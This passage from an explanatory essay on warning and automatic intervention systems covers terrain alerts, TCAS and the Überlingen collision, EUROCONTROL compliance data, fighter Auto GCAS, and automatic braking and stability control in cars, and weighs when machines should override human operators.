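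Whether a crew can safely disbelieve a terrain warning depends on where the aircraft is. At 35,000 feet they can, because the aircraft is above the highest mountain by more than any ordinary altimeter error. During a descent through cloud near high ground, they can't rule out terrain this way. Suppose that interference tripled the number of false alerts on a route where 1 alert in 8 had been genuine. Only 1 in 22 would then be genuine, but a crew that received one while flying low in cloud should still climb.

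Switching off the look-ahead function would stop the false alarms, and on equipment like the Superjet's the basic modes would still work from the radio altimeter. But the crew would lose the earlier warning, and they would have to remember to switch the function back on before descending towards real terrain.

### The freedom to refuse

Yeates describes pilots as the "final authority" for the safety of the flight. The captain at Mount Salak used that authority to silence a correct warning. If the aircraft had been able to fly the escape maneuver automatically, as some fighters can, the people on board might have survived.

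An airliner that responded automatically to every warning would also make seven needless escapes for every necessary one, if the British ratio is right. Many would happen near a runway that was missing from the database, while the aircraft was low and slow and perhaps close to others. Under spoofing, it might climb needlessly through the altitudes of other traffic. Automatic recovery would not have helped the aircraft in Paris, because the system did not detect the danger.

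If a crash is as bad as 10,000 needless climbs, as in the earlier comparison of harms, a pilot who refuses a warning has to be right at least 9,999 times out of 10,000. A pilot looking down a wide valley in sunshine may well be that reliable, but nobody is that reliable when judging whether a database contains an error. The freedom to refuse a warning is therefore a safeguard when the pilot has independent evidence, but mostly a danger when the pilot has only a theory.

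Current procedures make roughly this distinction, some more strictly than others. As the BEA describes it, Airbus's procedure calls for full nose-up and full thrust at night or in cloud, even on a caution, which matches IATA's advice. Under the procedure in Business Aviation Insider, crews act immediately on a warning, but on a caution they evaluate the situation before adjusting the flight path. It has no separate instruction for cloud, although it refers operators to their own manuals. "Too low, terrain", the alert that the Paris crew should have heard, is a caution.

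Manufacturers could also make it impossible to switch off the look-ahead function while a red warning is sounding. Pilots would still decide whether to climb, and they could still disable the function beforehand at an airport known for false alerts. With this change, the Superjet's captain would have kept hearing "avoid terrain" for as long as the mountain was in front of him. The drawback is that a crew dealing with another problem would also have to listen to false warnings, which can keep pilots from hearing one another, as a needless "pull up" did to the airline crew in 1976.

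## Traffic collision avoidance: a machine that tells pilots what to do

When two aircraft are about to collide, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) tells each crew which way to go. The rules now require pilots to obey it even when an air traffic controller has told them to do the opposite. TCAS gives pilots less choice than a terrain warning does because a pilot who refuses its instruction can also undo the other crew's correct response, while one who wrongly refuses a terrain warning endangers mainly his own aircraft.

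Interest in a collision avoidance device grew after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and the FAA chose TCAS in 1981. It became mandatory in the United States in 1993 and in Europe and the Middle East in 2000. Like the terrain systems of the time, it was advisory.

### From a radio reply to an instruction

TCAS uses transponders, the radio sets that aircraft already carry to answer radar on the ground. It sends out its own radio signals, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. The delay before a reply gives the other aircraft's distance, the reply contains its altitude, and a directional antenna gives a rough bearing. The system doesn't depend on controllers or ground radar, but it can't detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. In 2006 a business jet whose transponder had inadvertently been switched off collided with a Boeing 737 over Brazil.

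From successive replies, the computer works out how fast the distance is shrinking:

time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

If the time is short and the altitudes are too close, the crew first gets a traffic advisory. They hear "Traffic, traffic", look for the other aircraft and prepare to manoeuvre, but are not supposed to do so yet. If the danger continues, they get a resolution advisory (RA), such as "Climb, climb". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers exchange messages so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The instructions are only vertical because TCAS measures the other aircraft's bearing too roughly to choose a safe turn.

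On the night of 1 July 2002, two airliners were flying over southern Germany at about 36,000 feet on tracks that crossed at a right angle. They were closing at about 710 knots, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. Both crews got the traffic advisory when the aircraft were 9.94 nautical miles apart, or 50 seconds at that speed. They got the RAs at 7.11 miles, or 36 seconds. Based on an altitude difference of only about 50 feet, the RAs told the lower crew to descend and the upper crew to climb, so that neither aircraft would have to cross the other's altitude.

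TCAS assumes that a pilot starts to respond within five seconds and then changes the vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. The usual target is 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, which takes about three seconds to reach. Counting half of those three seconds as lost, each aircraft could move this far before the closest approach:

change in height = 25 feet per second × (36 − 5 − 1.5) seconds ≈ 740 feet

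The separation then depends on what both crews do:

| Upper crew, told to climb | Lower crew, told to descend | Vertical separation at closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs | Descends | About 1,500 feet |
| Climbs at half the rate | Descends | About 1,150 feet |
| Stays level | Descends | About 800 feet |
| Stays level | Stays level | About 50 feet |
| Descends | Descends | About 50 feet |

A terrain warning nearly always calls for a climb away from a fixed obstacle, whereas TCAS has to select between manoeuvres. A crew that follows its instruction perfectly can still have the outcome shown in the last row of the table.

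### Überlingen

A Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots on board near the town of Überlingen, Germany. Everyone on both aircraft died. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* identifies the flights as Bashkirian Airlines Flight 2937 and DHL Flight 611.

A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. His colleague was resting, a night-time practice that management had tolerated for years. Technical work had left the controller without the visual alert that normally marks conflicts on the radar screen, and he was busy with a late arrival at another airport. He noticed the danger less than a minute before the collision.

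| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | "Climb, climb", just as the pilot pushes the nose down | "Descend, descend"; the pilot starts down about two seconds later |
| 33 | The co-pilot says that TCAS is telling them to climb; the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
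| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | "Increase descent" |
| 13 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" to the controller |
| 8 | "Increase climb"; the co-pilot objects again | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's captain had already begun to follow one urgent instruction when he received a second, conflicting one. The co-pilot was right both times, but he had no official duties on that flight. The controller's second call ended the discussion. The controller then made things worse by telling the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was approaching from the left.

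The captain's choice was less strange under the rules of 2002 than it seems now. His manual forbade manoeuvres opposite to an RA, but it also called the controller's instructions the most important means of avoiding collisions. International rules left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The crew had studied TCAS but had never practised with it in a simulator, and their airline said they had never had a real TCAS event. Seventeen months earlier, a Japan Airlines captain had likewise followed a controller's order to descend when TCAS told him to climb, and had nearly hit another of the airline's aircraft, which was also descending.

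The Boeing's pilots responded correctly but still died in the collision. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed several hundred feet below it.

TCAS could reverse its instructions if a crew went the wrong way, but only under strict conditions, because frequent reversals would make pilots distrust it. One condition was that the aircraft had already moved more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended almost side by side, so neither crew got a reversal. The later version 7.1 of TCAS can also reverse its instructions when two aircraft climb or descend together.

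### Why the controller has to give way

The BFU blamed the late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against its RA, but also the contradictory rules. It concluded that the only sensible procedure was to follow the RA at once and then tell the controller. It accepted that the pilot should have the final say in principle, but thought he had "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

That is a strong claim, and the circumstances at Überlingen support it. The Tupolev's crew had seen the Boeing's lights, but on a dark night they couldn't judge its distance or height. An aircraft on a collision course also stays at nearly the same place in the window and looks small until the last few seconds, when it suddenly grows. The sight of another aircraft's lights at night is therefore poor evidence against an RA, unlike a daylight view of a valley ahead, which gives a pilot good evidence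 against a terrain warning.

The controller didn't know that either crew had an RA until they told him, and the Boeing's crew couldn't report theirs for 23 seconds, partly because the radio channel was busy. His instruction would have been reasonable a minute earlier, but by the time he gave it, TCAS was about to select the opposite direction.

Under international rules, pilots must now follow an RA even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the RA. Once a crew reports an RA, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path and is no longer responsible for separating it from other traffic affected by the manoeuvre. The controller becomes responsible again when the crew returns to its clearance or accepts a new one. IATA tells crews to report any RA that takes them off their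 clearance and to return to their assigned level when TCAS announces that the conflict is over.

American guidance has a wider exception that lets a crew disregard an RA if they have definitely identified the other aircraft by sight and can be sure of staying clear of it. This is sensible near an airport in good weather, but it depends on the pilot looking at the right aircraft.

### How often pilots obey

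In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, checked how crews respond to RAs. They used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of Europe and examined 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least eight seconds.

They used two definitions of compliance. Under Method A, a pilot complied if the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed eight seconds after the RA. This is strict for a pilot who was descending when told to climb, because even a model pilot needs longer. Under Method B, a pilot had five seconds to react and complied if the vertical speed then changed as much as it reasonably could.

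| Response after eight seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Too weak | 24 per cent | 31 per cent |
| No response | Not counted separately | 9 per cent |
| Opposite | 34 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Excessive | 5 per cent | 4 per cent |

The international federations of airline pilots (IFALPA) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) publicised the harsher figures. Their paper *TCAS Needs Your Help!* warns that 34 per cent of crews manoeuvred in the opposite direction, but most of those crews probably didn't. Under Method A, a climbing aircraft told to level off counts as going the wrong way if it is still climbing after eight seconds. Method B counts a response as opposite only if the pilot changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction, as the Tupolev's pilot did, and this was rare.

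Pilots' own reports fit Method B quite well. The *TCAS RA Survey*, which covered the five years to 2017, found that about 15 per cent of pilots who had experienced an RA had been involved in one that the crew did not follow properly. It estimated that crews failed to follow around 11 per cent of all RAs. Under Method B, crews did not respond or did the opposite in 10 per cent of cases. Outright refusal therefore seems uncommon, and the larger problem is that many pilots respond late or too gently.

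The averages overstate how well pilots follow RAs, though, because about 65 per cent of the RAs were only instructions to level off. Such an RA typically comes when an aircraft climbs or descends quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is flying 1,000 feet beyond that altitude. The crew often intends to level off anyway. When the instruction was to climb or descend, only about a quarter of pilots were following it properly after eight seconds by Method A, and just under a third by Method B.

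Pilots in level flight did worst. Thirty-eight were told to climb or descend, as both crews were at Überlingen, and by Method B only two were following the instruction properly after eight seconds. Twenty-four showed no response. The sample is small, and radar that updates every four seconds can miss the start of a manoeuvre. But delay doesn't explain every case, since in nearly a quarter of all climb and descend RAs still active after twelve seconds, the crew had not responded.

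Michalski and Drozdowski also found that poor responses were common at high altitude, which counts against the usual explanation that pilots ignore RAs because they can see the other aircraft. They didn't investigate the reasons. Some crews could not comply because their TCAS wasn't issuing RAs. In a two-week sample of airline flights, TCAS was set to give traffic advisories only on about 0.6 per cent, and was off, broken or missing on another 1.4 per cent.

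In the study's close encounters with a descend RA, the average vertical distance between aircraft was 407 feet when pilots followed the RA, 295 feet when they responded too weakly and 60 feet when they went the wrong way. These averages come from only 18 cases. The study doesn't calculate how much poor compliance adds to the risk of collision, because that would require knowing how close the aircraft would have come without TCAS.

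A rough model illustrates how much crews' responses matter. Suppose that 100 encounters would end in collisions without TCAS, and that only one crew in each gets an RA, as happened in 84 per cent of the European encounters. Suppose also that a full response prevents 95 per cent of the collisions, a weak one prevents half, and no response or an opposite one prevents none. If every crew responds fully, five collisions remain. If crews respond to climb and descend RAs as they did under Method B, about 48 remain, and nearly half of TCAS's potential benefit is lost. These success rates are invented, and crews may respond better when the danger is obvious.

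### Letting the autopilot respond

Traditionally, a pilot who gets an RA disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus says that crews fail to follow RAs correctly in more than 40 per cent of cases, and offers two functions to improve this. One makes RAs less frequent by having the autopilot approach the assigned altitude more gently when there is traffic nearby. The other connects TCAS to the autopilot, which then flies the RA. If the autopilot is off, the pilot gets guidance on the main flight display instead.

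The pilot can still disconnect the autopilot at any moment and fly the RA by hand, or refuse it. But if he is surprised and does nothing, the autopilot follows the RA, whereas with an ordinary TCAS his inaction would amount to disobeying it.

Bainbridge's objection to using people as transducers applies more strongly here than it did to terrain warnings. The computer chooses the manoeuvre, the rules require the pilot to follow it, and a dial shows the required vertical speed, so it is hard to say what the pilot contributes by moving the controls. A needless RA is also much less disruptive than a needless terrain escape, because it usually moves the aircraft a few hundred feet with mild acceleration, and TCAS gives no RAs close to the ground.

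Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied fully in 68 per cent of their experimental runs. Automatic resolution advisories raised that share, but greatly reduced compliance with crossing climbs, in which the aircraft has to climb through the other one's altitude. Pilots may have taken over because their aircraft seemed to be heading towards the danger. Training also improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

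### ACAS X and the position in 2026

The successor to TCAS is ACAS X, developed for the FAA. Engineers wrote the rules for TCAS by hand, including the conditions for a reversal. For ACAS X, they instead describe how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave, including pilots who respond late, and assign penalties to collisions, needless alerts and reversals. A computer then works out in advance which instruction has the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stores the answers in a table, which the equipment uses in flight.

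The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, gives pilots the same kinds of instruction as TCAS and coordinates with aircraft that still have the older system. Its main advantages should be fewer needless alerts and better use of uncertain data. It doesn't force pilots to follow its instructions, but fewer needless alerts might make them more willing to.

By 2026 TCAS and the newer ACAS Xa were both in use. Europe requires version 7.1 of TCAS, while the United States allows several versions of TCAS as well as ACAS Xa. Pilots still fly many resolution advisories by hand.

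TCAS doesn't give an RA to an aircraft descending below about 900 feet, where a sudden manoeuvre can be dangerous and nuisance alerts would be common. On 29 January 2025, a regional jet about to land at Washington National Airport hit an army helicopter at roughly 300 feet, and 67 people died. The jet's crew had heard "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds earlier, but there was no RA for them or an autopilot to follow.

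### Whose control grew

Pilots gained control over whether they collide, but lost the choice of manoeuvre. They had little chance of making that choice well on a dark night at a closing speed of 710 knots. The new rules also gave them clear authority to leave a controller's clearance, which they had lacked at Überlingen. But a crew's control now depends partly on what the other crew does. The Boeing's pilots knew of the danger in time, had a workable way to avoid it and had the authority to act, but the other crew's descent cancelled the effect.

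Controllers lost authority, usually for less than a minute at a time, but it is less clear that they lost control over the outcome. The controller in Zurich wanted to keep the aircraft apart, and they would have stayed apart if the Tupolev's crew had followed its RA instead of his instruction. The controllers' own federation, IFATCA, joined IFALPA in appealing to pilots to comply better with RAs, and so to put them ahead of controllers' instructions. Controllers do have a legitimate complaint that an aircraft can leave its assigned altitude before they know why. Some countries now send RAs directly to controllers' radar screens, though no international rule covers how controllers should use them.

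Rule-makers and designers gained the most authority. At Überlingen, the system told one crew to climb because of a 50-foot difference in altitude and a rule against crossing altitudes. Nobody in either cockpit or in Zurich had time to take part in that choice. The designers could settle the method years in advance, but the system works only if crews who have never met can rely on one another to obey its instructions.

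## Automatic recovery in fighters and automatic braking in cars

Apart from the autopilots that can fly a collision avoidance manoeuvre, the systems described so far help only if the operator notices the alarm and acts on it. Fighter pilots can't always do that. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of pilot deaths in the F-16 fighter to controlled flight into terrain. The share of deaths is probably higher than the share of losses because pilots who don't know the ground is close have no reason to eject.

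The US Air Force eventually gave the F-16 the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over the controls and flies the aircraft away from the ground. Carmakers similarly added automatic braking to their collision warnings. Each hazard therefore has both a system that warns and one that acts, so the two can be compared.

### Why warnings failed fighter pilots

In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification Roadmap*, a report for the FAA on bringing the technology to light aircraft, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) name four states in which a pilot may need the system: fixation on one thing, too many tasks, disorientation, and incapacitation. A warning fails for a different reason in each state.

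A warning can't help an unconscious pilot. In 2018 Del Bagno, a pilot with the Thunderbirds display team, pulled 8.56 G (8.56 times the force of gravity) after flying upside down. Task & Purpose reports that he blacked out for five seconds and regained consciousness one second before impact, too late to pull out of the dive.

A pilot who is concentrating hard may hear the alarm without taking it in, much as the crew of Flight 401 missed their altitude chime. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Human Error Caused Fatal F-16 Crash* describes a pilot who flew into the ground in Utah while practising night attacks on ground targets. Investigators thought he was probably concentrating on lining up the attack and did not realise how low he was.

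An alarm helps even less when the pilot is disoriented. A pilot in cloud or darkness can feel level while the aircraft is banked steeply. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Investigation*, this kind of confusion killed an F-16 pilot over Michigan in December 2020, at night, in bad weather and without working GPS. A "pull up" warning is useful only if the pilot knows which way is up, because pulling back on the stick when the aircraft is upside down steepens the dive.

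Fighters also fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, so a warning that comes early enough for a slow pilot will also sound on ordinary attack runs. The height an aircraft needs to recover from a dive is roughly:

height needed = (rate of descent × delay) + (speed² ÷ (g × (G − 1))) × (1 − cosine of dive angle)

The first part is the height lost before anyone acts, and the second is the height lost in the curve of the pull-up. Here g is the acceleration of gravity and G is how hard the aircraft pulls. For a fighter in a 30-degree dive at 500 knots that recovers with a 5 G pull:

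| Delay before the pull-up | Height needed |
|---|---|
| None | 740 feet |
| 2 seconds, for an alert pilot | 1,580 feet |
| 5 seconds, as long as Del Bagno's blackout | 2,850 feet |

These figures leave out any safety margin and the time it takes to roll upright and build up the pull. Even so, a warning that gives the pilot five seconds to react has to sound at almost four times the height at which an automatic system has to act. A pilot who planned to bottom out at 1,500 feet would set off that alarm on every dive but never come close to triggering the automatic recovery. Giving the system authority over the controls can therefore reduce nuisance alerts, because it doesn't have to allow for human reaction time.

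### How the recovery works

Auto GCAS uses GPS and a digital terrain database, as an airliner's terrain warning does. It scans the stored terrain around the aircraft's present and predicted position and starts the recovery "at the last instant", in AFRL's description. The computer checks whether the aircraft would clear the ground by a small margin if the recovery began now. It does not intervene until that margin is about to run out, and then it rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up. It has to roll first because pulling up only lifts an aircraft that is more or less upright.

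If the pilot has not acted by the last moment, the system performs the same recovery whether he is unconscious or merely busy, so it doesn't have to determine what is wrong with him. A pilot who is awake and aware of the ground will normally have started to pull up already, so the predicted path clears the terrain and the system does not intervene. According to Defence Blog, the system runs in the background and needs no action from the pilot, who can override it.

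On the F-35, a newer fighter, the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does not respond, it temporarily takes control, steers the aircraft out of danger and hands control back, according to Host in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*. After a recovery in the light aircraft that LeClair and colleagues have in mind, the autopilot could keep flying until the pilot switched it off, disconnect with a suitable announcement and delay, or return to its previous state. The choice matters because a pilot who has just regained consciousness may not be ready to fly.

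On 5 May 2016 an allied pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training manoeuvre. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that Auto GCAS detected the coming crash and rolled the aircraft upright. That August the pilot visited Edwards Air Force Base in California to meet the squadron that had tested the system. They met in an auditorium named after Major Aaron George, a pilot from the squadron who died with a photographer in 2001 when their jet flew into the ground. The jet didn't have Auto GCAS, and the squadron's commander told Air Force Reserve Command that an automatic recovery could have saved them both.

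### Do no harm first

Auto GCAS has three design requirements, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes last because the system runs on every flight and the pilot needs it on very few.

Suppose that 10 flights in every million would end in a crash into terrain, and that the system prevents 98 per cent of those crashes, the share that AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives. Suppose also that the system itself causes one crash per million flights by acting wrongly. LeClair and colleagues propose judging such systems by a risk ratio, as engineers already do for traffic collision avoidance:

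risk ratio = (crashes not prevented + crashes caused) ÷ crashes without the system

Here the ratio is (0.2 + 1) ÷ 10, or 0.12. The system is still well worth having, but it causes five of every six crashes that remain. Counting one life per crash, raising the 98 per cent to 99 would save one life in ten million flights, while halving the chance of a wrong action would save five.

Under the first requirement, harm means creating a risk of collision where there was none. LeClair and colleagues want two safeguards against this in light aircraft. The pilot must be able to disconnect the system and take manual control immediately. The collision avoidance computer must also send its commands through an ordinary certified autopilot, which applies its own limits to how fast it moves the controls. A faulty command could still send the aircraft the wrong way, but it could not cause a sudden, full movement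 of the controls.

Interference is a milder failure. An automatic recovery that comes too early, when the pilot had the situation under control, spoils a manoeuvre but leaves the aircraft safe. If the pilot would have to step in to prevent an accident, LeClair and colleagues place the event under the first requirement instead of counting it as a nuisance. They rank avoiding interference above preventing collisions partly because pilots of light aircraft often ignore or disable warning systems that bother them.

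A disoriented pilot may feel sure that the recovery is wrong and override it, much as the captain at Mount Salak silenced a correct warning. Removing the override would prevent this, but it would also remove the pilot's protection against a faulty system. In most of the cases the system is meant for, though, the pilot does nothing, so the recovery goes ahead.

### The fighter record

The tests ended in the autumn of 2010. According to Air Combat Command, the researchers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. From this, one can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate was below 1 in 560, but only for planned tests in which the pilots were awake.

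By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had the software. AFRL credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. In December 2026 the head of manufacturer Lockheed Martin's Israeli business gave the newest figure, at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The pilots presumably outnumber the aircraft because some F-16s have two seats.

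Both organisations helped to build the system, so they have reason to count generously. I still find these saves more convincing than most of those credited to terrain warnings. Auto GCAS waits until almost no time is left, so it is hard to argue that the pilot would have recovered without it, and almost impossible if the pilot was unconscious. The totals don't give a rate, though, because they don't include the number of flights or the number of crashes that the system failed to prevent. AFRL's figure of 98 per cent describes what the system can prevent, and it deserves the same caution as the forecasts for TAWS.

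Auto GCAS has also been unavailable when it was needed. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an F-16 that crashed in South Korea after a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after takeoff. In less than 30 seconds, several essential systems began to fail, including Auto GCAS and the inertial navigation system, which shows the pilot the aircraft's heading and its attitude relative to the horizon. The fault thus deprived the pilot of both the instruments needed to avoid disorientation and the system that protects a disoriented pilot. Investigators never found the cause of the power loss.

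The loss of GPS over Michigan suggests a similar weakness. Bad weather and failed navigation make pilots more likely to become disoriented, and a recovery system that depends on GPS may be least reliable then. Airliners use a radio altimeter as a backup for the map, but it is little help to a fighter in a steep dive.

Air forces are adopting the system anyway. The F-35 received it in 2019, and in September 2026 Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported plans to fit it to two types of carrier aircraft. After Taiwan lost an F-16V and its pilot in January 2026, lawmakers pressed the air force to install the system sooner. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that the whole fleet should have it before the end of 2028. But the air force said that a computer failure could have caused the January crash. If so,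 Auto GCAS might have failed too, as it did in South Korea.

Light aircraft autopilots normally pull less than 2 G, so these aircraft need more room to recover than a fighter at the same speed, but they fly much more slowly and seldom dive at the ground. LeClair and colleagues tested a recovery system on 53 flights, using a commercial autopilot and automatic throttle. It avoided the terrain in recreations of real accidents and gave few nuisance activations. Because the computer could choose among several escape paths, it could avoid terrain with gentler manoeuvres than the engineers had expected. The tests also exposed critical deficiencies in the software, and 61.3 hours of flying is far too little to measure rare failures.

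### Warning and braking in cars

Forward collision warning uses sensors such as cameras and radar to track the vehicle ahead, and alerts the driver if a crash is near. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) goes further and applies the brakes if the driver has not done so. The argument about reaction time applies here too. A car approaching a stationary vehicle can just stop in time if it begins to brake at:

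time before impact = speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose the car brakes hard on a dry road, at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, and a driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond to an alarm.

| Speed | Latest start for automatic braking | Latest useful warning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 0.6 seconds before impact | 2.1 seconds before impact |
| 40 mph | 1.1 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| 62 mph | 1.8 seconds | 3.3 seconds |

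A driver who is 2.6 seconds behind a car that is turning off the road often knows the car will be out of the way in time, and finds the warning annoying. At 1.1 seconds, the danger is much more likely to be real. Automatic braking that starts late still slows the car, but a late warning doesn't help a driver whose foot is still moving to the pedal at impact. A car at 40 mph that brakes over only half the distance it needs to stop will hit at 28 mph, with half its original energy.

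Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, measured how these systems affected crash rates on real roads. She worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund. Many carmakers then sold the systems as optional extras, so she could compare cars that had them with cars of the same model that did not. She used police reports from 22 states between 2010 and 2014 and counted crashes per insured vehicle year, so that a model did not look more dangerous just because more of its cars were on the road.

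| System | Fewer rear-end crashes | Fewer rear-end crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | 27 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Braking up to 19 mph, with no warning first | 43 per cent | 45 per cent |
| Warning, with braking at higher speeds too | 50 per cent | 56 per cent |

On these figures from Cicchino, a warning alone reduced crashes by just over half as much as a warning with braking, and injury crashes by little more than a third as much. For every 100 crashes without either system, 73 remained with a warning alone and 50 with a warning and braking. Low-speed braking did better than a warning alone, even though it gave the driver no notice.

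People who pay extra for safety equipment may also drive more carefully, which would make every result in the table look better than it should. Cicchino adjusted for other safety systems on the car and other influences on crash risk, according to an earlier version of her study, but statistics can't fully correct for how careful a driver is. This problem affects the difference between warning and braking somewhat less, because both groups of buyers chose a safety system. But different makers offered different systems, so part of that difference may come from the quality of the sensors or the kind of person who buys each brand.

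The results also changed a good deal as IIHS added data. Its *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) originally gave the reduction from automatic braking as about 40 per cent. The figure rose to 50 after the institute added another carmaker and, for some states, another year of crashes. The effect of warnings on injury crashes changed more. The Day's *Front crash prevention cuts down on rear-ending accidents, IIHS finds* reports a 6 per cent reduction that could have been due to chance, and Cicchino says she was surprised it wasn't larger. The later figure of 20 per cent is better evidence, but I wouldn't rely on it heavily. In both versions, braking prevents many more injuries than a warning does, which Cicchino attributed to braking lowering the speed of the crashes that still happen.

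Later studies of other cars have also found reductions in rear-end crashes of up to about 50 per cent. These studies measure how well the systems work in ordinary traffic, where many crashes happen at modest speeds. The systems have more trouble at high speeds and in the dark, and there has been a long dispute in the United States about these conditions.

### The American braking rule

In May 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), made automatic braking compulsory on new cars and light trucks from September 2029. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, apply the brakes at up to 90 mph if a crash with a vehicle is imminent, and detect pedestrians both in daylight and in the dark. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year.

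By the end of 2023, twenty carmakers had fitted automatic braking to at least 95 per cent of their vehicles under a voluntary agreement, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report in French. The argument is therefore about how well the systems must work. The industry's trade group sued in January 2025, calling the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology. Its president, John Bozzella, said the standard would make cars brake unpredictably and confuse their drivers.

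That complaint is partly justified. On a dry road, a driver can swerve about six feet to one side in a second, which is often enough to miss a car ahead. At speeds below about 35 mph, automatic braking can wait until less than a second before impact, when the driver can no longer steer clear. At 62 mph, it has to start 1.8 seconds before impact, when the driver still can. Auto GCAS waits until the pilot has run out of choices, but a car that must stop completely from 62 mph can't wait that long, so it will sometimes brake for a driver who was about to steer clear.

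But a driver who has no plan to avoid the crash needs help even more at 62 mph, because the crash will be worse. A designer could partly address both concerns by having the car brake a little later and accepting a slower collision, but the rule requires the car to avoid contact in its tests.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from 2029 to September 2031. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had not consistently avoided contact at high speed or in low light. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The 2029 date stands unless the agency completes the change, as Jacob (2026) points out in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*, although some trade publications described the extension as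 settled. NHTSA has also asked for evidence on how dangerous unexpected braking is, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*.

Some of that evidence may come from heavy trucks, which the rule doesn't cover. *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, reports that drivers have complained of sudden braking set off by the shadow of an overpass or by a guardrail on a bend. In May 2023 NHTSA began to investigate certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road, in some cases to a complete stop in a traffic lane. The complaints give little indication of how often this happens, but a truck stopped on a motorway is a serious hazard to traffic behind it. A false collision warning would only have irritated the driver briefly.

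### Stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC), which deals with skids, also brakes without waiting for the driver, but has caused much less argument. A computer compares how sharply the car is turning with how sharply it should be turning, given its speed and the position of the steering wheel. If the two differ, the system brakes individual wheels and, if necessary, reduces engine power until they match. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Electronic Stability Control (ESC) systems can reduce the risk of fatal crashes* (2013) describes the aim as keeping the vehicle "traveling along the intended path".

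A car can leave that path in two ways. If the rear tyres lose their grip, the back swings out and the car turns too much, which NHTSA calls spinning out. Braking the front wheel on the outside of the bend counters the spin. If the front tyres lose their grip, the car "plows out", turning too little and running wide. Braking the rear wheel on the inside of the bend helps turn the car into the bend.

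A warning would be nearly useless against a skid, which can develop in a fraction of a second. Even a driver who noticed the skid at once couldn't brake each wheel separately, as ESC does, because one pedal controls all four. The driver still decides where the car should go, and the computer uses the position of the steering wheel to determine that direction. ESC will therefore help the car follow the driver's steering even if it leads towards a tree. It also can't create grip on a road that has none.

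IIHS's *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue* reports that ESC reduced the risk of a fatal crash of any kind by 33 per cent. It reduced the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash, the kind in which a skidding car typically leaves the road, by about half. The 33 per cent figure comes from comparing otherwise identical models with and without ESC. The cars with ESC were newer, so researchers had to adjust for age, and some error may remain in that adjustment.

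A recent government study, *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (Webb, 2025), reached a similar conclusion. It examined crashes from 2013 to 2015 and found that, after allowing for vehicle type and speed, the risk of a single-vehicle crash that began with a rollover was 47.7 per cent lower with ESC. The United States has required ESC on new light vehicles since September 2011, and its benefits are still spreading as older cars leave the road. IIHS did not expect the share of registered cars available with ESC to reach 95 per cent until 2032.

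### When a warning is enough

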